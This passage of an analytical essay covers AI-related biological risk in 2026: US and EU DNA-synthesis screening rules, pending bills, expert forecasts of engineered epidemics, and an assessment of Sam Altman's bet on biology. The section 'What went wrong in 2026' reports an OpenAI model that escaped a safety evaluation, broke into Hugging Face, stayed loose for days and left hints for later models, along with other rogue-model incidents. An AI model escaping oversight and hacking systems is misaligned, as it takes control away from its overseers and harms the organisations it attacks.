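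| November 2026 | National policy | Funding rule returns with testing and penalties |

President Biden's administration issued the 2024 framework under an executive order on AI. The framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to the health department's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and left suppliers to attest to their own compliance. President Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025. In May he signed a new order that called for stronger enforcement, but officials missed its August deadline by 15 months.

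Specialists disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues wrote that the May 2025 order revoked the funding requirement, but Hovde and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that federally funded researchers still had to buy from companies that screen. A supplier deciding how much to spend on compliance would have had good reason to wait.

The White House released the replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that NIST has verified. They must also confirm each customer's identity, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records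 for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; Wang, 2026) summarises scientists' comments to *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but pointed out that NIST must do a lot of work quickly without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, but thinks some of its key wording is vague. Both men had signed the June letter, so neither was likely to oppose the principle.

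The policy's main limit is that it covers only federally funded purchases. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that 75% of American life-science research has federal funding. If DNA purchases follow the same pattern, a quarter would fall outside the rule, and the share could be larger because pharmaceutical companies are major buyers. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to start. A later president could also revise the policy.

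### The Cotton-Klobuchar bill

Only Congress can close that gap permanently. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do so on 29 January 2026, three days after Altman's town hall. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to people in the United States, regardless of who paid for the research.

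The Commerce Department would have a year to write the regulations, which would require:

- screening of orders against an official list of dangerous sequences, with a fast procedure for additions;
- checks on customers' identity and legitimacy;
- a confidential way for suppliers to pool information about suspicious orders, since each company sees only its own;
- audits, including unannounced tests in which officials try to get a dangerous order accepted.

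Universities and other institutions with good records could get faster reviews, and harmless products could be exempt from the customer checks. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and an individual up to $500,000. The Commerce Department would have to update the regulations at least every two years. The sponsors call screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a wider biosecurity strategy.

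As introduced, the bill doesn't explicitly require suppliers to keep records of their orders, although the June letter's signatories considered this essential. Auditors would presumably need some records, but a company could satisfy an auditor without keeping them for the eight years the federal policy requires.

The Office of Senator Cotton lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. Members of both parties introduced a House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, on 31 August, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills were still pending when the Nuclear Threat Initiative reviewed them on 12 November, after the midterm elections.

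The signatories had asked Congress to act in the current session. The Initiative now wants the sponsors to combine the bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not enacted by then expire, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Legislators in California and New York have also proposed state rules.

### Cost and competition

Screening software is cheap, but having experts review flagged orders is expensive. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* explains that because the price of DNA has fallen while wages have risen, companies that screen find it harder to compete with those that don't. A broader duty to screen could add to their costs.

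Supporters reply that a universal rule would remove the advantage of not screening. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest burden came from not knowing what screening counted as good enough. Companies feared spending too much or too little, and researchers didn't know which orders would cause delays. A clear standard would help with both problems, but only if officials wrote one that suppliers could follow.

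Hovde and colleagues also cite a British analysis that estimated £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. This figure depends heavily on assumptions about how likely a catastrophe is and how much screening reduces that likelihood. If the true benefit were less than about 29% of the estimate (1 ÷ 3.5), screening would cost more than it saved. By this estimate, a small reduction in the risk of a pandemic could justify the cost, but nobody has measured how much screening reduces the risk.

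The support of large companies has also raised suspicions of regulatory capture, in which established businesses shape rules to keep out competitors. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour a mandate, accept that larger companies can comply more easily and could benefit. The concern is reasonable because about four companies control much of the market for bulk DNA.

Hovde and colleagues consider capture unlikely. They argue that the four companies compete fiercely with each other, and that dozens of smaller ones specialise in long or difficult sequences, where screening is a small part of the cost. A start-up can also screen orders with free software. These are good reasons to think that screening itself would not drive small companies out. Certification might still do so if NIST and the Commerce Department made it slow or expensive.

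### Suppliers and rules abroad

A strict national law could send customers to cheaper foreign suppliers that don't screen. The Senate bill addresses this by covering anyone who sells to people in the United States, wherever the seller is based. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign companies that wanted their business would have to comply, and might then find it simpler to screen all orders. Mehta and Hopkins therefore think American rules could reduce the risk from about half of orders worldwide.

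This is plausible for large exporters, but a company with no American customers would face no such pressure. Screening in China is also hard to assess. Major suppliers such as BGI belong to the international consortium and say they screen, but by January 2026 only one Chinese company had attested to following the US framework. China has no national screening policy.

Britain published guidance in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. National authorities would enforce it, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A supplier with revenue of $400 million could face a fine of $20 million, far more than the maximum damages in the Senate bill. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. *Strengthening global biosecurity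 for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that, because no binding global standard exists, the scrutiny an order receives can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without ordering it from anyone. The November policy requires new synthesizers bought by federally funded researchers to block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

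The Senate bill covers companies that make or sell the machines, but it doesn't clearly require a machine to check each job. The Commerce Department could clarify this in its regulations, but a later administration would find it harder to drop a clear requirement in the law.

Neither measure deals fully with older machines. Wang reports a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that many are already in use and remain open to misuse. The federal policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require them to. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 goals, but as far as they can tell, nobody is working full-time on securing them.

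## Whether biology was a reasonable bet for 2026

By early December 2026, no AI-enabled biological attack had become public. The AI failure that drew the most attention that year was a computer break-in in July, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked another company. If that counts as something going "visibly really wrong", Altman lost his bet on biology. The bet could still have been reasonable, and a year without an attack is very weak evidence about whether one will happen in the next ten years.

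### What Altman was betting on

Altman's bet was about what kind of visible failure to expect if one happened, not whether one was likely. The events of 2026 can therefore test only biology's share of such failures, and they don't test it well. Someone who gave biology a 40% share would still expect 60% of failures to be of another kind, and a sceptic who gave it 10% would expect 90%. A failure unrelated to biology is therefore only 1.5 times as likely on the sceptic's view (0.9 ÷ 0.6).

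Nobody appears to have published a forecast of biology's share of AI failures. Researchers have instead asked how likely a biological catastrophe is. That leaves out smaller events, such as a foiled plot, that could also count as visible failures.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the VCT, the virology test on which models now far outscore individual experts.

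Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, further testing with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers put the risk at 1.5% from then on. But they may have pictured a model from the 2030s that was also much better than o3 at everything else, in which case the 1.5% figure doesn't apply to o3.

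A small yearly risk adds up. If the chance is p every year, and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is

1 − (1 − p)^10.

A constant risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over ten years, and 1.5% a year to about 14%. The real risk would probably change over that period as both models and defences improved.

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if leading models also had to stay closed and resist jailbreaks, and major economies required synthesis screening. Neither condition held in December 2026. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the new American screening rule covered only federally funded purchases.

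The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after they learned the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The estimates cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and AI would matter in only some of the attacks.

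Forecasts varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Over ten years, those figures amount to one chance in 2,000 and almost one in ten. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then the respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

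*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates a 0.15% chance per year, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%, that an individual or very small group will deliberately start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies the number of people who could make a suitable virus without being stopped, the share of them who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt would succeed.

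Righetti's estimate rises to about 1% a year, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, if AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. Active Site's trial found nothing close to that much help in the laboratory, so the 1% estimate does not apply to 2025 models. Eleven reviewers who used the same model arrived at 0.1% and 0.6%.

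### The "one-in-five" figure

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a much higher number, a "one-in-five chance" that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm "that could kill millions" within five years. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts in 37 countries by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland.

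The experts answered anonymously, saw a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own, a process called the Delphi method. There were three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21%, or 12% if companies and governments took practical precautions.

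That category includes malware and autonomous, chemical, nuclear and biological weapons. The survey counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Its one-in-five estimate is therefore not the chance of AI killing more than a million people, and the survey gives no separate figure for biology.

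| Estimate | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Forecasting Research Institute's later survey | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% before the trial's results, 0.2% after |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group, per year | 0.15%, or about 1% with much more capable AI |
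| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from any AI-enabled weapon or cyberattack, over five years | 21%, or 12% with practical precautions |

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk rather than forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more (1 − 0.9^18). The risks are probably linked, which would make the combined chance lower, but the experts still seem to have assigned high probabilities fairly readily.

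One survey question closer to Altman's bet asked the experts which three risks most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks, the category that includes biological attacks, was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts picked it.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

All these numbers rest on judgement, because there is no record of AI-enabled epidemics. Earlier forecasts of unconventional attacks give little reason to trust such judgement. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No biological attack with mass casualties followed, but insurgents in Iraq used chlorine bombs, so whether the predicted attack happened depends on what counts as one.

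Specialists also tend to give higher figures than generalists. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biological-risk expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction this century, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The median superforecaster gave 0.01%. The experts might understand the danger better, or people who already fear it might be more likely to study it.

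Even the lower estimates justify precautions, since a 0.2% annual chance of an event that kills 100,000 people means 200 expected deaths a year, and the worst epidemics would kill far more. These estimates give less support for the bet on biology. If a visible AI failure had a 10% chance in 2026, an epidemic with a 0.3% chance could account for at most 3% of that chance. Biology was a good bet only if smaller events also counted, or if Altman thought the risk was much higher than the median expert did.

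### What went wrong in 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, discovered in July that someone had broken into its systems. The intruder was an OpenAI model that had escaped during a safety evaluation. *Five Things* reports that the model had probably been loose for days and left hints for later models about how to do the same. Nine days after the break-in, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their models down.

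*Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports more cases. In some, OpenAI's models reached sites belonging to Australia's government, and in another they attempted to hack one run by the US education department. Altman said in October that the company would disclose further incidents, none of them as serious, and called them "a sign of things to come".

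It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in amounts to something going "really wrong". In Allen's *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), an Axios interview from September, Altman said of AI in general that "it has all gone quite well so far". If he was right, nothing had gone wrong enough to settle the bet. But the break-in was certainly visible, and it had nothing to do with biology. Altman's other warning at the town hall, about trusting AI agents too early, was closer to what happened.

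The public record on biology is thinner. Two criminal cases in the autumn involved ricin, a poison that doesn't spread from person to person:

- In the United States, a federal grand jury indicted an Ohio man for possessing it, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*. Neither of the two charges concerns the use of AI.
- In India, investigators charged a doctor and two other men over an alleged plot to poison people in public places, directed by Islamic State contacts abroad, according to IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026).

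Neither case is publicly known to have involved AI, and both show that some people still try to obtain biological weapons without any obvious need for a chatbot.

Extremists do use AI for other kinds of violence. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The count weakens the idea that violent people won't bother with these tools, but it isn't specific to biology and doesn't show that they want to use them to make a virus.

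Anthropic's five research cases come closest to a biological incident, but Anthropic did not claim that any of the researchers meant harm. The headline of Elgan's *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (2026) is much stronger than these cases support.

Hacking would have been a better bet even in January. AI-led cyberattacks had already happened, some on a large scale, whereas no AI-enabled biological attack was publicly known. Hacking also needs no laboratory, so an AI model can do most of the work by itself. The best argument for choosing biology was that a biological attack could kill far more people, which may be what Altman meant by "really wrong".

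### Why a quiet year proves little

Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The first sees a 99.7% chance of a year without one, and the second a 98.5% chance. After one such year, an observer who started out thinking both equally likely to be right should favour the lower figure by 50.3% to 49.7%. It would take about 90 years without an epidemic to make the lower figure three times as likely to be right as the higher one.

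Preparation also takes time. Kimi K3's weights came out in late July, so anyone who began serious laboratory work with its help would have had little more than four months by early December. Governments may have foiled plots and kept them secret. If an unusual outbreak began, investigators might need years to establish whether someone had caused it.

An attack in 2026 wouldn't have proved Altman right about AI either. The attacker might have been a trained biologist who used a chatbot only for help with an email. Investigators would have to show that AI had made a difference, and even then they could learn little from a single attack about how often to expect others. A new laboratory trial with current models could change informed opinion far more than another year without an attack.

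### Altman's other warnings

Altman had already told the American commentator Tucker Carlson in a 2025 interview that people could misuse AI to engineer a pandemic on the scale of Covid, according to Storyboard18, an Indian business site. He returned to the subject in his April 2026 interview with Axios and in the June letter on DNA screening.

By September, Altman was emphasising loss of control and concentrated power instead. In a post quoted in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026), he called these the two ways that AI progress "could go very badly". He named them again to the UN Security Council on 23 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

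Altman may not have changed his mind. The thing most likely to go wrong in one year may not be the greatest long-term danger, and the Hugging Face break-in had given him an obvious reason to talk about control. But someone who heard only his September speeches wouldn't know that he had recently considered biology a reasonable bet.

At the UN, Altman also said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, whether people estimated it at 10% or 0.1%. In the 2025 survey, the median expert thought that more capable AI could add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a mass epidemic, twelve times the lower of Altman's two figures.

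Two weeks later he sounded more relaxed. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. He wouldn't give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. The two statements are consistent if he would tolerate ordinary misuse but not catastrophes. A biological attack could be either, depending on how many people it killed, and a company can't know that when it decides how strict to make a classifier.

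### Amodei's essay of the same day

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI, on the day of Altman's town hall. In it, he calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" and explains why, which Altman did not do in his brief answer.

He argues that society gets some protection from deliberate plagues because few people have both the motive and the ability to release one. Those most able to do it tend to have doctorates, stable careers and a lot to lose, while those who want to kill at random usually lack the skill and discipline. A sufficiently capable model could remove that protection by guiding a "disturbed loner" through the whole process.

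Righetti's model shows how much depends on this. He assumes that a laboratory biologist with a doctorate is now ten times as likely as an ordinary science graduate to try to make a dangerous virus in a given year. This is consistent with Amodei's argument, because a violent graduate may choose a gun only because they can't make a virus. Righetti assumes that the rate among graduates would double if AI made it possible for them to make one. Amodei's argument suggests that it could rise much further, but neither has the data to settle the matter.

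Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may not want biological weapons even when they can make them, because they could infect themselves, would struggle to target particular victims, and would need months of patience. He accepts that this may save us, but calls it "very flimsy protection". He also "would bet against" attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. He expects the danger to build up across millions of people and several years.

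That doesn't conflict with Altman's bet, which was about what kind of failure it would be if one occurred, while Amodei's was about timing. Both could have been right, and a year without an attack fits Amodei's prediction slightly better.

Altman and Amodei disagree more about defence. Altman called for a move from blocking to resilience, but Amodei wrote that expectations of defence "should be limited", because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise tests, vaccines and treatment. He wants better detection, air purification and vaccines, but expects prevention to remain the main protection until technology improves. He is right that many defences are slow, but the laws he proposes for AI companies can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, which was Altman's worry.

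Amodei also makes a stronger claim about existing models than Altman did. He writes that, according to Anthropic's measurements, they may have been "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas by mid-2025. Active Site's trial results, published soon afterwards, are compatible with a doubling for novices in the laboratory but not a tripling.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

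Altman and Amodei both sell the technology they warn about. A warning that a model could help start a pandemic also advertises how capable the model is, and can support rules that smaller companies and open-weight developers would struggle to follow. Each man's preferred defence also suits his company. Altman's preference, resilience, would let OpenAI distribute its models widely while the public paid for much of the protection. Amodei prefers strict safeguards, which are part of Anthropic's reputation.

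The companies make this accusation about each other. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction", and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, which quotes the memo, points out that Altman had himself called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in 2015. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

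Platformer also reports that OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill, tried to weaken the EU's AI Act and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. This record fits poorly with the theory that Altman's warnings are meant to bring in strict rules and shut out competitors. It fits better with a company that wants credit for caution without many legal duties. It could also fit one that sincerely fears the technology but dislikes those particular laws.

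Some evidence suggests that the fear is sincere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost every AI leader its journalists ask in private names a deadly pathogen as the greatest worry, though Axios says this "isn't a likely scenario". Spending is more convincing than a remark to a journalist, even a private one, and Amodei writes that biological classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models.

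Altman gave no data for his bet, so his listeners had to rely on his judgement, and his financial interests were a fair reason to discount it. Those interests are no reason to discount a randomised trial or a published test score, which can be assessed without trusting him. He could also be sincere and still be wrong. The virologists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had no obvious reason to exaggerate, yet their median forecast was that 40% of novices with AI would complete the laboratory tasks, and only 5% did.
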